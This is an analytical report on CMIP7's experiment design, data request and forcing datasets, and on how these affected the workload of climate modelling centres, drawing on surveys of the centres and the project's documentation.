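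The survey needs to ask separately about computing, waiting for inputs, interpreting the request, preparing files and filling in documentation. "How satisfied were you with the size and scale?" combines all of these, so the answers can't show how much each one added to the load. It would be more useful to ask how many person-months each task took and which experiments the centre would drop first. The survey could also ask whether the same list would have been manageable if every input had arrived on time, to separate the effect of size from that of lateness.

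CMIP has since moved in this direction in its surveys on the priority experiments proposed for CMIP7. The *Fast Track v1 survey analysis* gives centres' comments on individual experiments, including which ones they expected to run. The CMIP International Project Office's *Fast Track v2 survey analysis* (2024) reports the centres' replies separately from those of the wider community.

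## Choosing the required and optional experiments

The organisers of CMIP7 divided its experiments into three groups. Every participating centre must run the first group, the DECK. The second, the Assessment Fast Track, is a set of 58 priority experiments meant for the next IPCC report, and a centre may run all, some or none of them. The remaining experiments belong to community MIPs, which design them and set their own timetables.

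Dunne and colleagues present this design as a response to the complaints about CMIP6. The CMIP Panel picked individual experiments from ten MIPs for the Fast Track, and it no longer endorses whole MIPs with their full lists of experiments. Any MIP can still register with CMIP, ask for advice and use the shared forcings and data network, but it no longer has to fit its work to a common deadline.

### The required core

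The required core grew from five experiments to eight. The table gives their minimum lengths in simulated years, with one ensemble member each.

| Experiment | CMIP6 | CMIP7 |
|---|---|---|
| Control at 1850 conditions | 500 | 400 |
| Abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide | 150 | 300 |
| Carbon dioxide rising 1% a year | 150 | 150 |
| Historical simulation from 1850 | 165 | 172 |
| Atmosphere with observed sea temperatures | 36 | 43 |
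| Three runs with a fixed sea surface | – | 90 |
| Total | 1,001 | 1,155 |

CMIP6 already required the historical simulation as a separate item, and CMIP (2024) moved it into the DECK "to reduce confusion". The new experiments are the three runs with a fixed sea surface. They simulate only the atmosphere and land, and hold sea temperatures and sea ice at the model's own pre-industrial values for 30 years. One run keeps everything else at 1850 levels, another applies present-day human influences, and the third quadruples carbon dioxide.

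Researchers use these runs to calculate effective radiative forcing, which is how much a change in the atmosphere alters the planet's energy balance before the sea surface warms in response:

effective radiative forcing = N (changed atmosphere) − N (1850 atmosphere)

where N is the energy arriving from the sun minus the energy leaving for space. Two models with the same carbon dioxide can trap different amounts of energy. Without these runs it is hard to tell whether one model warms more because it traps more energy to begin with, or because its clouds and ice amplify the warming more. CMIP6 only encouraged centres to do them. According to CMIP's *Consultation* (2023), the background document for the first survey of centres, the Panel made them compulsory because they are well tested and need very little computing.

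The largest increase comes from the experiment that quadruples carbon dioxide, which researchers use to estimate a model's eventual warming. The ocean takes thousands of years to finish warming, so they plot the remaining energy imbalance against the warming so far and extend the line to where the imbalance reaches zero. They then halve the warming at that point to estimate the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The line tends to bend as the run goes on, so 300 years give a better estimate than 150.

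Dunne and colleagues recommend the longer run but do not require it. A centre that stops at 150 years simulates 1,005 years for the core, only four more than in CMIP6. Most of the computing goes into the runs with a full ocean, which total 1,022 years with the extension and 872 without it, compared with 965 in CMIP6. The core therefore has more experiments but probably needs about as much computing as before, mainly because the control is 100 years shorter.

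A centre's other choices can lengthen the core again. Because the control has to match the longest experiment, a centre that extends a projection to the year 2500 needs a control of about 750 years. Centres can now run the historical simulation with either prescribed concentrations or prescribed emissions of carbon dioxide. A centre that does both still needs a second control and a second historical simulation, which add 572 simulated years at the new minimum lengths. In March 2024, 18 centres told the CMIP International Project Office that they planned to do both.

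The Panel turned down or postponed several other additions. Some researchers wanted an extra required set for Earth system models, because the DECK does not characterise them fully. Panel members replied that many of these models lacked a stable control run and that the proposed experiments needed more testing. The Panel also refused a "DECK-lite" that would have let high-resolution models take part with less computing. There was a good case for an ocean-only experiment, since most centres would probably run it anyway, but its forcing dataset was being discontinued and a new protocol would not be ready in time. CMIP's *Consultation* (2024) describes the ocean-only experiment and a land-only one as possible later additions to the DECK.

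The Panel was strict about what could enter the core, but it did not remove any experiments to make room. If both of these candidates are added, the core will have doubled from five experiments to ten.

### The size of the Fast Track

A task team drew up the first list for the Fast Track in 2023, after talking to the MIPs and other interested groups. The Panel revised it after two rounds of consultation and presented a final version in March 2024 to the working group that oversees CMIP. CMIP reports that the working group then endorsed it.

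The simulated years in the table are sums of the minimum lengths that Dunne and colleagues give for each experiment. The last column shows how many of 25 centres planned in January 2024 to run the experiments then on the list. It gives a range where the number differed between experiments from the same MIP.

| MIP | Subject | Simulated years | Centres planning to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AerChemMIP | Air pollutants and chemistry | 1,764 | 12–15 |
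| DAMIP | Causes of past climate change | 1,548 | 14–15 |
| CFMIP | Clouds and feedbacks | 796 | 16–19 |
| C4MIP | Carbon cycle | 600 | 17–18 |
| RFMIP | Radiative forcing | 532 | 18 |
| ScenarioMIP | Projections to 2100 | 474 | 25 |
| LMIP | Land surface | 172 | 14 |
| DCPP | Ten-year forecasts | 100 | 16 |
| PMIP | Past warm climates | 100 | 14 |
| GeoMIP | Deliberate cooling with stratospheric particles | 50 | 11 |
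| Total | | 6,136 | |

The three DAMIP experiments repeat the period since 1850 with changes in only greenhouse gases, only aerosols, or only the sun and volcanoes. Comparing them with the full historical simulation shows how much each factor contributed to the warming. Chaotic weather adds noise to the result, so DAMIP asks for three ensemble members of each experiment. Each experiment therefore takes 3 × 172 = 516 simulated years, and all three take 1,548, about a third more than the whole DECK. The comparison also needs at least three members of the historical simulation, which adds 2 × 172 = 344 years to the core.

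Repeat runs account for more than a third of the years in the Fast Track. If centres ran only one member of each DAMIP and AerChemMIP experiment, the total would fall from 6,136 years to 3,928. That would cut more years than dropping AerChemMIP, although the results would be harder to interpret. The AerChemMIP figure may be too high. Dunne and colleagues count six members, or 1,032 years, for its simulation of the past without modern air pollution, whereas CMIP had asked for three. The other three may be the historical runs that go with them.

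The DECK and the Fast Track together total 7,291 simulated years, or nearly 9 million core-hours at EC-Earth3's rate. This excludes extensions of the projections beyond 2100, which add between 50 and 400 simulated years each. The optional part is about five times the size of the core, compared with about twenty times for the high-priority optional experiments in CMIP6. This is a large reduction for a centre that used to run almost everything. The Met Office, for example, simulated about 60,000 years for CMIP6, roughly eight times the new total.

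Consulting the centres reduced the optional part only slightly. Excluding the DECK, the first proposal had 6,727 simulated years, the second 5,867 and the published version 6,136. AerChemMIP cut its request to ease the computing load. CFMIP's request grew from 501 years to 796, partly because respondents to the first survey had suggested another experiment, with carbon dioxide at half its pre-industrial level, and the Panel agreed. But the Panel held back a set of experiments on tipping points, such as the dieback of northern forests, because it thought their design was not mature enough.

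### What the centres said about the list

All 25 centres in the January survey planned to run the projections, and between 11 and 19 planned to run each of the other experiments. If all these plans had been firm, every experiment on the list would have passed the CMIP6 test of about eight committed centres.

The amount of computing each experiment needs explains only part of the difference in support. AerChemMIP and DAMIP have the largest requests and below-average support, and several centres said that running these experiments would depend on their resources. But GeoMIP's request is for only 50 simulated years, and it received the least support. One centre called the GeoMIP experiment a "moral hazard", presumably because research on artificial cooling might weaken efforts to cut emissions. The land-only run also needs little computing but attracted only 14 centres. Another centre pointed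 out that the staff time required can range from minimal to prohibitive, which a count of simulated years does not measure.

The *Fast Track v1 survey analysis* also reports why some centres planned to run only some of the experiments. Nine said there were too many experiments, and four said the work of publishing the data was unclear. Others said that some experiments did not suit their model or fell outside their remit as a national agency. The proposal, including the DECK, came to 8,338 simulated years, but fewer than ten centres chose the range from 5,000 to 10,000 when asked how many years would be realistic.

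In the March survey, 27 of 28 centres said they intended to contribute to the Fast Track, with data due by the end of 2026. When asked whether the Panel should reduce the number of experiments, eight centres said yes, seven said no, 11 said no but wanted continuing guidance, and two gave other answers.

The eight centres that wanted cuts did not agree on what to cut. Only two experiments were named twice: a sudden pulse of carbon dioxide, which C4MIP was already withdrawing, and a simulation of the climate of 127,000 years ago, which the Panel kept. The Panel also kept the ten-year forecast, the GeoMIP experiment, the halving of carbon dioxide and a carbon-removal experiment, each of which one centre had wanted to cut. A third of the centres may well want a shorter list without all agreeing on any one experiment to drop.

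Most of the centres that opposed cuts seem to have believed that the optional experiments really were optional. One expected to run only the DECK and the projections by the deadline, so the length of the list made little difference to it. Another thanked the Panel for separating out a limited number of experiments and was happy to choose among them itself. A third thought the number was fine as long as it didn't grow. If centres really are free to choose, removing an experiment takes it away from those that wanted it without saving any work for those that would have skipped it.

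The wider community was also fairly content. In a parallel survey by the CMIP International Project Office, 30 of 35 respondents said no experiments were missing. Suggested additions included experiments on ice sheets, carbon removal and land use.

### How optional experiments become expected

The projections are officially optional, but every centre planned to run them, so in practice the core is closer to 1,629 years than to 1,155. The Panel strongly encourages centres to start with the highest-emissions scenario and a very low one, which together take 158 years, so a centre that runs only these two still covers the range of likely futures.

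The pressure to run the other experiments comes mainly from the IPCC. Mackallah and colleagues expect the most critical evaluations in its next physical science report to rely on the Fast Track. Dunne and colleagues call each experiment "explicitly optional", but CMIP's guidance for modellers says that each group "is encouraged to complete" the Fast Track. A centre that has to justify its budget to a government may treat that encouragement as close to a requirement.

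A short list might even increase the pressure to run every experiment. Nobody could run all of the roughly 300 experiments in CMIP6, so an incomplete record was normal. With a few dozen priority experiments, a gap is easier to notice. In January, one centre accepted that nobody expected every model to run everything, but thought that offering a "manageable" set still implied that most models would attempt most of it.

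The new design lets the MIPs set their own timetables, but eight of the nine that replied to the community survey still planned to follow the IPCC's. The ninth felt it was too small to do so. Five of the nine had experiments in the Fast Track and so had little choice. The rest presumably wanted their results in the IPCC report. Respondents also urged the Panel not to imply that the Fast Track would be the only set of simulations relevant to the IPCC. This is understandable, but much of the CMIP6 problem will return if centres also hurry to finish the community MIPs in time for the report.

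The January plans, however, suggest that centres were willing to decline experiments. Apart from the projections, each experiment had between six and 14 centres that did not plan to run it. But the centres made these plans almost three years before the data were due, and a centre that sees its competitors running an experiment may change its mind. In March, one centre asked the Panel to define the Fast Track as an operational part of CMIP, because the unclear status was leading some groups to push for more background science in it. The centre wanted to limit this work so that it could develop its next model.

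### The risk of too few models

If many centres decline an experiment, it may end up with too few models to compare. Researchers learn a lot from the spread between models. For example, they look for links between something observable today and the size of a future change, which are hard to establish with only five models. An experiment with 11 interested centres could end up with about that many if half of them ran late.

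Some centres suggested deliberately dividing the work among themselves. In the January survey, one proposed a broader list of experiments with a target number of models for each, so that centres could focus on those that suited them. In March, another said the MIPs should consider how many models an experiment needs and how to choose them, for instance by model family, capability or sensitivity to carbon dioxide.

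The designers of CMIP7 considered choosing models for individual experiments in advance, to save computing, but decided against it. Dunne and colleagues explain that similar models can respond very differently. The American model CESM2 and the Norwegian NorESM2 have very similar atmospheric components, yet when carbon dioxide doubles, CESM2 eventually warms by 5.2°C, one of the highest figures in CMIP6, and a version of NorESM2 warms by 2.5°C, one of the lowest. Picking one to represent both would have hidden most of the range. Models also can't be chosen in advance by their sensitivity to carbon dioxide, because nobody knows a new model's sensitivity until it has run the DECK. There is no single measure of quality to use either, since many highly sensitive models in CMIP6 reproduced other aspects of the climate very well.

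These are good reasons not to choose models before they have run anything, but much weaker reasons not to choose them after the DECK, when the results show which models differ in useful ways. Dunne and colleagues support choosing after the DECK for specialised projects, and suggest that centres could look for gaps in the range of models and fill them. This would be difficult for the Fast Track, because a centre that waited for everyone else's DECK results would have little time left before the IPCC deadline.

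The arguments also allow for a simple minimum, such as requiring any ten centres to commit to an experiment before CMIP lists it. CMIP6 had a similar rule for endorsing MIPs, but CMIP7 dropped both the rule and endorsement. The Panel now only advises MIPs to contact centres early, test an experiment with at least one model and rank their experiments in tiers. A community MIP with no deadline or endorsement may have more trouble finding enough models than MIPs did in CMIP6.

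### Whether the list will grow back

The CMIP7 data request covers 98 experiments, while the CMIP6 version that Mackallah and colleagues compare it with covers 294. The 98 include the DECK, the Fast Track and some experiments from MIPs with similar timetables.

The reduction is smaller than it looks because CMIP7 is still at an early stage. CMIP6 had about 190 experiments at a similar point, when its organisers published their plan in 2016, so CMIP7 is about half as large by this fairer comparison. Mackallah and colleagues attribute the lower number to timing and expect it to reach a level similar to CMIP6's over the rest of the phase if a planned second stage of the data request goes ahead. In that stage, MIPs could add their own requests with less central review.

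Forty-two MIPs have registered, up from 28 in February 2024. In CMIP6, 23 took part. CMIP asks MIPs to avoid duplication and not to repeat CMIP6 experiments with newer models, but it cannot stop them from asking centres for more experiments. Centres seem willing, as 22 of the 28 surveyed in March expected to run experiments for community MIPs after the Fast Track.

CMIP7, like CMIP6, has no limit on the total number of experiments. The organisers have tried to spread the work over time, so that a centre can finish the DECK and its chosen Fast Track experiments before it takes on anything else. This could work even if the list grows back to 300, but only if centres are not asked to run the later experiments at the same time as the first ones.

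## Cutting down the list of requested output

A centre also has to save, reformat and publish a list of variables for every experiment it runs. The CMIP6 data request contained 2,063 variables. The CMIP7 request contains 1,968, which is only 4.6% fewer, and 530 of them are new. The list is much better ordered, however. Mackallah and colleagues describe a small core at the top and a stated use for everything below it.

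The core consists of 135 Baseline Climate Variables, such as rainfall, near-surface wind and sea surface temperature. The organisers want 97 of them from every experiment and ensemble member. The other 38 take up more space, so the organisers want them only where someone has a clear justification, and then only for some ensemble members and years.

### Choosing the core

CMIP6 had priority levels too, but 1,206 of its variables had top priority by default. *Baseline Climate Variables for Earth System Modelling* (Juckes, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reports that only two models supplied even half of these. Each centre made its own selection, so even the models with the most output had few variables in common. For example, 34 models had the variables for an indicator of drought and 27 had those for an indicator of the growing season, but a study combining the two could use only 20.

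*Priority variables for evaluation and exploitation of WCRP climate simulations* (O'Rourke and Turner, 2022) reports that the organisers discussed a core list for CMIP6, but too late to use it. For CMIP7 they started earlier, with a survey and two workshops in the spring of 2022. Participants agreed that too many variables had top priority but did not agree on which ones to demote. Most of those who gave a view on the number thought 120 was about right, while others mentioned 80 or 50.

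Juckes and colleagues began with the 1,206 top-priority variables and ranked them in three ways: by the volume of data that users had downloaded, by the number of files downloaded, and by the number of models that had published the variable from the historical simulation. A variable's score was the best of its three ranks:

score = min(rank by volume, rank by files, rank by models)

A variable that ranked 300th by volume, 200th by files and 40th by models therefore scored 40. The resulting shortlist of 147 consisted of the 125 variables with the best scores and the fixed fields that users need to interpret them, such as the area of each grid cell.

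Using the best rank protects variables that one measure ranks unfairly low. A ranking by volume favours bulky data, such as daily winds at many heights, over a small monthly variable that almost everyone uses. File counts depend on how a centre divides its output. Lavoie and colleagues found that the monthly surface temperatures from EC-Earth3's historical simulations came in 9,450 files and those from CESM2 in 26, mainly because EC-Earth3 had a separate file for each year.

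The file count made almost no difference to which variables were chosen. Selecting by the number of models alone would have given the same monthly and fixed variables, and selecting by download volume alone would have given the same daily and sub-daily ones, except for daily cloud cover. What centres had already been willing to supply therefore determined most of the core, so they can produce it with little extra effort. The American project E3SM noted in January 2025 that the variables it already published were close to the new core.

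It also ties the core to past use, as several people pointed out in the 2022 survey. Researchers who plan electricity systems need hourly data on wind and sunshine, which CMIP has rarely provided. They mostly use other data, so their needs don't appear in CMIP's download records. The core also has no variables for atmospheric chemistry or biogeochemical cycles, which are essential for some research. Juckes and colleagues accept this omission because they meant the core as a minimum and expected the MIPs to ask for more.

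Experts then revised the shortlist. Of the 44 people who replied to the consultation, 29 reviewed individual variables, and more than half of those 29 looked at five or fewer. The team removed 27 variables and added 15. Nine of the 27 were duplicates or near-duplicates, and another nine were fixed fields published for 12 or fewer models. In 2024, the team dropped four more, including dissolved oxygen in the ocean, after discovering that some failed downloads over slow connections had been recorded as successful. The correction changed so few of the 135 variables that the selection seems fairly robust.

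The new core also closely resembles earlier lists. It includes 80% of the still-relevant high-priority variables from CMIP3, which dates from 2003. Juckes and colleagues want 90% of models to supply 90% of the core's fixed and lower-volume variables. This is a far smaller request than the 1,206, but it would still require much more consistency than CMIP6 achieved.

### What counts as high-volume

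The number of variables is a poor guide to the amount of data. Juckes and colleagues calculated how much space 10,000 simulated years would take for a model with a grid of about one degree:

| Type of variable | Gigabytes |
|---|---|
| Monthly, at the surface | 62 |
| Monthly, at 19 heights in the atmosphere | 1,182 |
| Daily, at the surface | 1,893 |
| Monthly, at every depth in the ocean model | 3,110 |

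One monthly ocean variable can therefore take up as much space as 50 monthly surface variables. A centre that cut its list by dropping small surface variables would save very little storage, although it would have fewer files to check.

Juckes and colleagues put 35 variables in the high-volume group, including 14 monthly ones with many levels in the ocean or atmosphere. The data request instead has 28 daily and 10 sub-daily variables in that group, which matches the number of daily and sub-daily variables in the whole core. Monthly ocean temperature at every depth therefore appears to be among the 97 variables wanted from every experiment. Daily rainfall and daily maximum temperature appear to be among the 38 that need a justification, even though they take up less space and matter greatly to people who study floods and heatwaves.

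### How concentrated use was

Download records support the idea of a small core, though they don't show how small it should be. Lavoie and colleagues analysed 236.7 million downloads of CMIP6 data up to January 2025, totalling about 41,000 terabytes. Across the variables, the median ratio of data downloaded to data available was 5, but the mean was 21 because some variables were far more popular than the rest. The ratio for monthly eastward wind was 955, while 18 variables had almost no downloads.

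The European Union's Copernicus Climate Change Service offers only 58 CMIP6 variables, less than 3% of the list, yet 3,551 people used its CMIP6 data in the year to August 2025. Its users can choose only from what it offers, so this does not prove that 58 are enough. Juckes and colleagues think climate services mostly need about ten. But some of those users want hourly data, which has about 730 times as many values as monthly data, so even a very short list could require a lot of data.

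A variable can be popular even if few centres provide it. One radiation variable had a download ratio of 1,353, higher than monthly eastward wind's. Juckes and colleagues had removed the radiation variable from their shortlist because it was available from no more than 12 models. Automated downloads may have inflated the ratio, but a core based largely on past supply can still miss variables that many people want.

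### A stated use for every variable

The request gives the reasons for its variables in 46 Opportunities, including one for the core. Each Opportunity describes a use of the data, links groups of variables to the experiments they should come from, and explains who needs them and why. In CMIP6, the corresponding links were in parts of the database that users could not easily see, so centres had trouble finding out why anyone wanted a particular variable.

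Five volunteer teams developed the Opportunities, covering the atmosphere, the Earth system, land and land ice, the ocean and sea ice, and the impacts of climate change. Anyone could propose an Opportunity. After the first public consultation, in the autumn of 2024, a group drawn from all five teams looked for overlapping proposals and asked the proposers to merge them.

Proposers also had to give each group of variables a priority. The top level, Core, contains only the Baseline Climate Variables. High is for variables the Opportunity needs to work, and Medium is for those that would let researchers go further. Low is for more speculative requests, such as data that a centre may already have on tape. CMIP6 ended up with 1,206 top priorities because proposers could promote their favourite variables to the top level. Reserving Core prevents this, but proposers still have an incentive to put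 everything else under High, and only review by other scientists discourages this.

A centre chooses the Opportunities it wants to support, and a software package combines their variables into one list for each experiment. The software can also estimate the volume of data. Since several Opportunities may need the same variable, dropping one removes only the variables that no other chosen Opportunity needs.

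The justifications could be more concrete. In the record for the core, CMIP's *Baseline Climate Variables for Earth System Modelling*, the field for the resources needed says that producing all the variables "should not impose excessive burdens" on centres. Centres could more easily check and dispute an estimate of storage or staff time.

### Why the list stayed long

The table compares the two requests. A physical quantity, such as air temperature, can count as several variables if people request it both monthly and daily, or both near the surface and higher up.

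| | CMIP6 | CMIP7 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-priority variables | 1,206 | 135 |
| All variables | 2,063 | 1,968 |
| Physical quantities | 1,272 | 1,163 |
| Groups of variables | 248 | 188 |
| Described uses of the data | 90 | 46 |

The fall in top-priority variables is by far the largest change, and it addresses a complaint from the 2022 survey. But the burden has fallen by less than this suggests, because some variables now ranked High are also essential to their Opportunities.

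The 4.6% fall in the total may understate the reduction. The request now lists about 130 variables twice, once for the whole globe and once for the region south of 30°S (CMIP, 2025). Counting each of these once would bring the total to about 1,840, or 11% below CMIP6. The number of physical quantities, which the double listing does not affect, fell by 8.6%. By all three measures, the list is a bit shorter than in CMIP6, after doubling between CMIP5 and CMIP6. But it covers only about a third as many experiments as the CMIP6 request, and it may grow when the community MIPs add theirs.

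The organisers removed many variables but added almost as many. If 530 of the 1,968 variables are new, at most 1,438 came from CMIP6, so at least 625 of the old ones were dropped.

Consulting users tends to lengthen the list. As with experiments, the person who asks for another variable rarely has to produce it, and can explain what it would be useful for. Few people have a reason to argue for removing a variable that someone else wants. CMIP7 also invited more kinds of users, including people who work on fisheries, health, cities and energy. This was a good way to find needs that CMIP6 had missed, but each new group was likely to bring new requests. CMIP (2024) describes the basic conflict as users wanting more variables while centres struggle with the size of the request.

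Albedo, the share of sunlight that a surface reflects, is a good example. Users can calculate it from other variables, and many models do not define it well, so there was a good case for leaving it out. But ocean and sea-ice researchers needed it for specific purposes, such as comparing models with an official list of climate observations. The teams decided to allow it in exceptional cases with a proper justification. That was reasonable, but the list will stay long if enough exceptions like this are allowed.

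Simplifying the request can make it larger. CMIP6 asked for atmospheric data on several sets of heights. For CMIP7, the atmosphere team moved the daily and monthly variables that had used seven or eight heights to a common set of 19, because centres would find this easier to produce. This more than doubles the data for each of those variables.

Consultation can also shorten a list. It cut the core's shortlist from 147 variables to 135, probably because the team had a rough target of 120 and clear reasons to reject duplicates and variables that few models supplied. The full request had no such target. Mackallah and colleagues describe the list of variables as an "inclusive collective ambition" and do not expect every centre to produce all of it.

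### What the centres had asked for

The centres had been fairly clear about what they wanted from the data request. In March 2024 the CMIP International Project Office asked them which of four descriptions best matched their hopes for it, and 27 answered.

| Preferred request | Centres |
|---|---|
| Compact, with variables already set up for CMIP6 | 6 |
| The same, with a small number of new variables | 17 |
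| New variables for analysing new model components | 4 |
| Extensive, to serve a broad range of community MIPs | 0 |

So 23 of the 27 wanted a compact request, and most of these would accept a few additions. A request in which more than a quarter of the variables are new does not fit that description well. A centre may still get the kind of request it hoped for by producing only the core and a few Opportunities. Choosing such a subset is now easier, but someone at the centre has to do it.

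Another answer in the same survey suggests that a short list might not have reduced the amount of output. The office asked what centres would do if a limited request came out in 2024 and a broader one two or three years later. Only one centre said it would rerun the priority experiments for the second request, while twenty-three said they would try to save the relevant output the first time by following the CMIP6 request as well as the new one.

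Saving extra variables during a run makes sense for a centre, because it takes much less work than repeating the run to get them. A short first list therefore saves less work if centres expect a longer one to follow. CMIP still plans a second stage for the community MIPs, so some centres may be storing data now for requests that nobody has made yet.

### Space-saving requests that added work

CMIP6 tried to reduce data volumes by asking for some variables over only part of an experiment. It might ask for three-hourly surface temperature from three years of a run. A centre that supplied the variable for all 165 years of the historical simulation would have published 55 times as much data as requested.

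When the designers of the CMIP7 request consulted the centres, they learned that many had ignored these limits. Some had published the variable for the whole experiment and others had left it out. Setting up a run to switch an output on and off takes extra work, and many centres evidently cared more about avoiding that work than about saving storage.

Only five of the 46 Opportunities in CMIP7 ask for limited periods. The organisers recommend them only for very bulky data, and CMIP (2025) describes them as optional for centres that need to reduce their data volume. The CMIP6 instructions were written with data volume in mind, but not the time someone would need to configure the model. Asking a few centres to try the instructions before making them part of the request would probably have been enough to reveal the problem.

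### Three releases become twelve

Respondents to the 2022 survey had also complained that the CMIP6 request had too many versions. In March 2024 the organisers planned three releases of the CMIP7 request, beginning that September, but by July 2026 they had published twelve.

The September release slipped to October and became a preview with only illustrative content. A second preview followed, then the three planned versions in November 2024, January 2025 and April 2025. The first of these still had significant gaps. The third was supposed to be final, but reviews by other CMIP teams then led to many scientific and technical corrections. Two more updates came out in April and July 2025, followed by five smaller ones. The first of the five contained errors that made it unsuitable for producing data, and the organisers replaced it four days later.

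In March 2024, one centre wrote that it "absolutely" needed a frozen request before starting its runs in early 2025. The first version that centres used to produce CMIP7 data came out in July 2025, by which time three of them had reached critical deadlines. Mackallah and colleagues consider the delay not too serious, because most centres were also behind schedule. But a centre that had kept to the original timetable would have had to start with an unfinished list.

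The later changes were not as bad as the number twelve makes them sound. The fourth of the five small updates, for example, affected less than 1% of the variables, according to CMIP. Centres can also use the version number to judge what to expect. A change in the third digit means a potentially disruptive revision, and a change in the fourth means a correction that should not disrupt anyone. But even a small correction can matter to a centre that uses the variable. CMIP (2026) reports that a group of hourly variables had mistakenly been listed for the region south of 30°S, and that the latest version lists them globally. A centre that had already saved only the southern part would have to repeat the run to get the rest.

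All this reflected a conflict between people who wanted fewer updates and people who wanted corrections as soon as possible. Publishing unfinished versions also gave centres something definite to comment on. The previews would have caused less trouble if the organisers had scheduled them as previews from the start and the other teams had finished their technical review before the supposedly final version came out.

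### New names for old variables

The most disruptive late change was a new way of naming variables. In CMIP6, monthly near-surface air temperature was called "Amon.tas". In CMIP7 it is called "atmos.tas.tavg-h2m-hxy-u.mon.glb", which includes further details such as averaging over time, the height of two metres above the ground and global coverage.

The new names are unambiguous, and software can check them automatically. Lavoie and colleagues found that users of CMIP6 data had downloaded about 783,000 files (some 1,000 terabytes) whose labels combined variables and categories that did not belong together. Users had to write their own tools to repair such files, and many wrote much the same tool.

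The names were not part of the data request's original design and came too late. Provisional names appeared in April 2025, after the version that was meant to be final, and the definitive names came in September, when centres were already using the request to produce data. The team in charge of the official vocabulary had started work only in early 2025, after the first full release. This happened despite a warning in the 2022 survey that changes to the technical structure would cause problems for the staff who had to implement them.

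The organisers made the change easier by listing both the old and new names for every variable, and their software accepts either. A centre can therefore keep the old names in much of its own code, but it still has to adapt the last steps of its workflow because the published files and directories must use the new names.

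## Supplying inputs and tools on time

Late forcings were the most common complaint in the 2022 survey. They can hold up most of a centre's work because experiments build on one another. The historical simulation and the two carbon dioxide experiments branch off from the control, and each projection starts where a historical simulation ends.

A correction can cause more work than a delay, depending on which years it changes. New values for 1850 can affect the control simulation and everything that branches off from it, a total of 1,022 simulated years in the CMIP7 core. They may also affect the spin-up. New values for the twentieth century mainly affect the historical simulation, which covers 172 years per ensemble member, and the projections that continue from it. The historical simulation ends in 2021, so new values for later years don't affect the core. PCMDI's *input4MIPs datasets CMIP7*,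 a public register of forcing files, lists a correction to fire emissions that changed only 2023, so it required no restarts.

The forcings also depend on one another. Many models do not simulate atmospheric chemistry, so they need ozone concentrations as an input. The ozone providers produce these with their own simulations, which need the volcanic forcing. CMIP released a volcanic dataset in January 2025. Centres that tried it found missing values after the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo. At a workshop that April, participants questioned its treatment of the 1963 eruption of Agung, whose effects it spread too evenly between the hemispheres. CMIP reports that fixing these problems changed the values for the control and forced the ozone providers to restart their simulations. The data on nitrogen deposition (nitrogen that settles out of the air) were late for the same reason.

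### The request for frozen inputs

The CMIP6 forcings came out in three releases over ten months. In the March 2024 survey by the CMIP International Project Office, ten of the 28 centres had comments or concerns about the plans for CMIP7. One asked for final, fixed forcings early enough that "one iteration of model integration suffices". Another concern was having to repeat control runs, even with a model from CMIP6. High-resolution models needed the data most urgently, because their runs take longest.

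One suggestion was to finalise the 1850 values first, so that centres could run the spin-up, the control and the two carbon dioxide experiments while the providers finished the other years. This was a sensible compromise, since the control and the carbon dioxide experiments make up 850 of the 1,022 simulated years.

CMIP tried to let centres start early, but the inputs kept changing. In January 2025 it offered a provisional volcanic dataset for spin-up and expected later versions to have only minor effects. On 27 March it announced that models with their own chemistry had every dataset they needed for the control and historical simulations. Two months later it announced the replacement of the volcanic data, including the values for the control, so centres that had started promptly were the most likely to have runs to repeat.

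CMIP then said it would make no further updates and would only retract faulty data. The full set of historical forcings was ready on 29 October 2025, two months after the date given in May. In February 2026 CMIP announced another error, a jump in the ozone data between the control and the start of the historical simulation. The corrected version contained about 10% more ozone for the historical period. On 12 February the Panel's co-chairs advised centres that use the dataset to repeat the control, the historical simulation and other affected runs if they could. Four days later CMIP said the control should use the old version. A centre that had followed the first advice immediately would have started repeating 400 years of the control unnecessarily.

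Repeating one historical simulation with EC-Earth3 would take 17 days at the speed the model achieved in CMIP6, and would cost about €4,000 in computing. With a model as slow and expensive as UKESM1, it would take 48 days and cost €55,000. The modelling centre would also have to format and check the output again, and CMIP preferred that it finish the new run before starting its projections.

A strict freeze would have avoided this work, but it would also have left the ozone error in every model that uses the dataset. In March 2026, CMIP took a middle course with an error in the nitrogen data. Centres that had already run their simulations could keep them, and the others were to use the new version. This saves computing, but the models no longer all have the same inputs, which the common forcings were meant to ensure. CMIP asked to hear from any centre that ran both versions, presumably to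 find out how much the difference matters.

Tests before release catch only some errors. CMIP invited centres to try preliminary scenario data in October 2025, yet a later version of the emissions for the first two scenarios omitted all emissions from fires. Centres that had used that version had to rerun their simulations. The *Documentation for the CMIP7-ScenarioMIP emissions dataset* (2026) recommends the corrected version, which came out on 10 April.

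### Work that moved off the centres

Many of the people who organise CMIP also have jobs at modelling centres or universities. For CMIP7, they have had help from paid staff at the project office hosted by the European Space Agency. CMIP (2026) lists openings for a software engineer in November 2022 and a science and infrastructure support officer in September 2024. The office passes on the status and known errors of the forcings, runs question-and-answer sessions and arranges meetings for centres that are short of time. Centres therefore spend less time chasing the provider of each dataset.

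Centres also get more to read. Between late January 2025 and early June 2026, CMIP posted about 25 updates for them, at least five with a survey or form to fill in. The office does not produce the forcings, so it could announce the delays but do little to prevent them. Funding a dataset does not guarantee that it will be right the first time. O'Rourke notes in the slide set *CMIP* (early 2026) that the European Space Agency funded the volcanic, greenhouse gas and ozone datasets. The volcanic and ozone data needed the most disruptive corrections.

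The Rapid Evaluation Framework automates a different task, comparing models with observations. CMIP launched it in October 2025 with results from CMIP6 models. According to *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), it runs a standard set of comparisons as soon as a centre publishes its data, so the developers learn of biases immediately. A centre can also run the software on its own computers before publication. The comparisons cover the historical simulation, so they do not show which models' projections deserve more weight. CMIP also warns users not to treat the results as a list of good and bad models.

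The framework probably saves more work for outside researchers than for the centres. Researchers no longer have to write the standard comparisons themselves, but centres have to save the variables the software needs, and follow an extra quality checklist if they want to be sure their data will work with it. O'Rourke expects any expansion of the framework to need dedicated resources, and a new governing body will have to approve or refuse each additional comparison.

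The documentation form is shorter than in CMIP6, when about half of the institutions never described their models. The new form, Essential Model Documentation, covers a model's components, its grids and the publications that describe it. A centre can reuse a grid description that another centre has registered. But a centre cannot publish any data until reviewers have accepted its form, so centres that skipped the CMIP6 forms now have more documentation to do.

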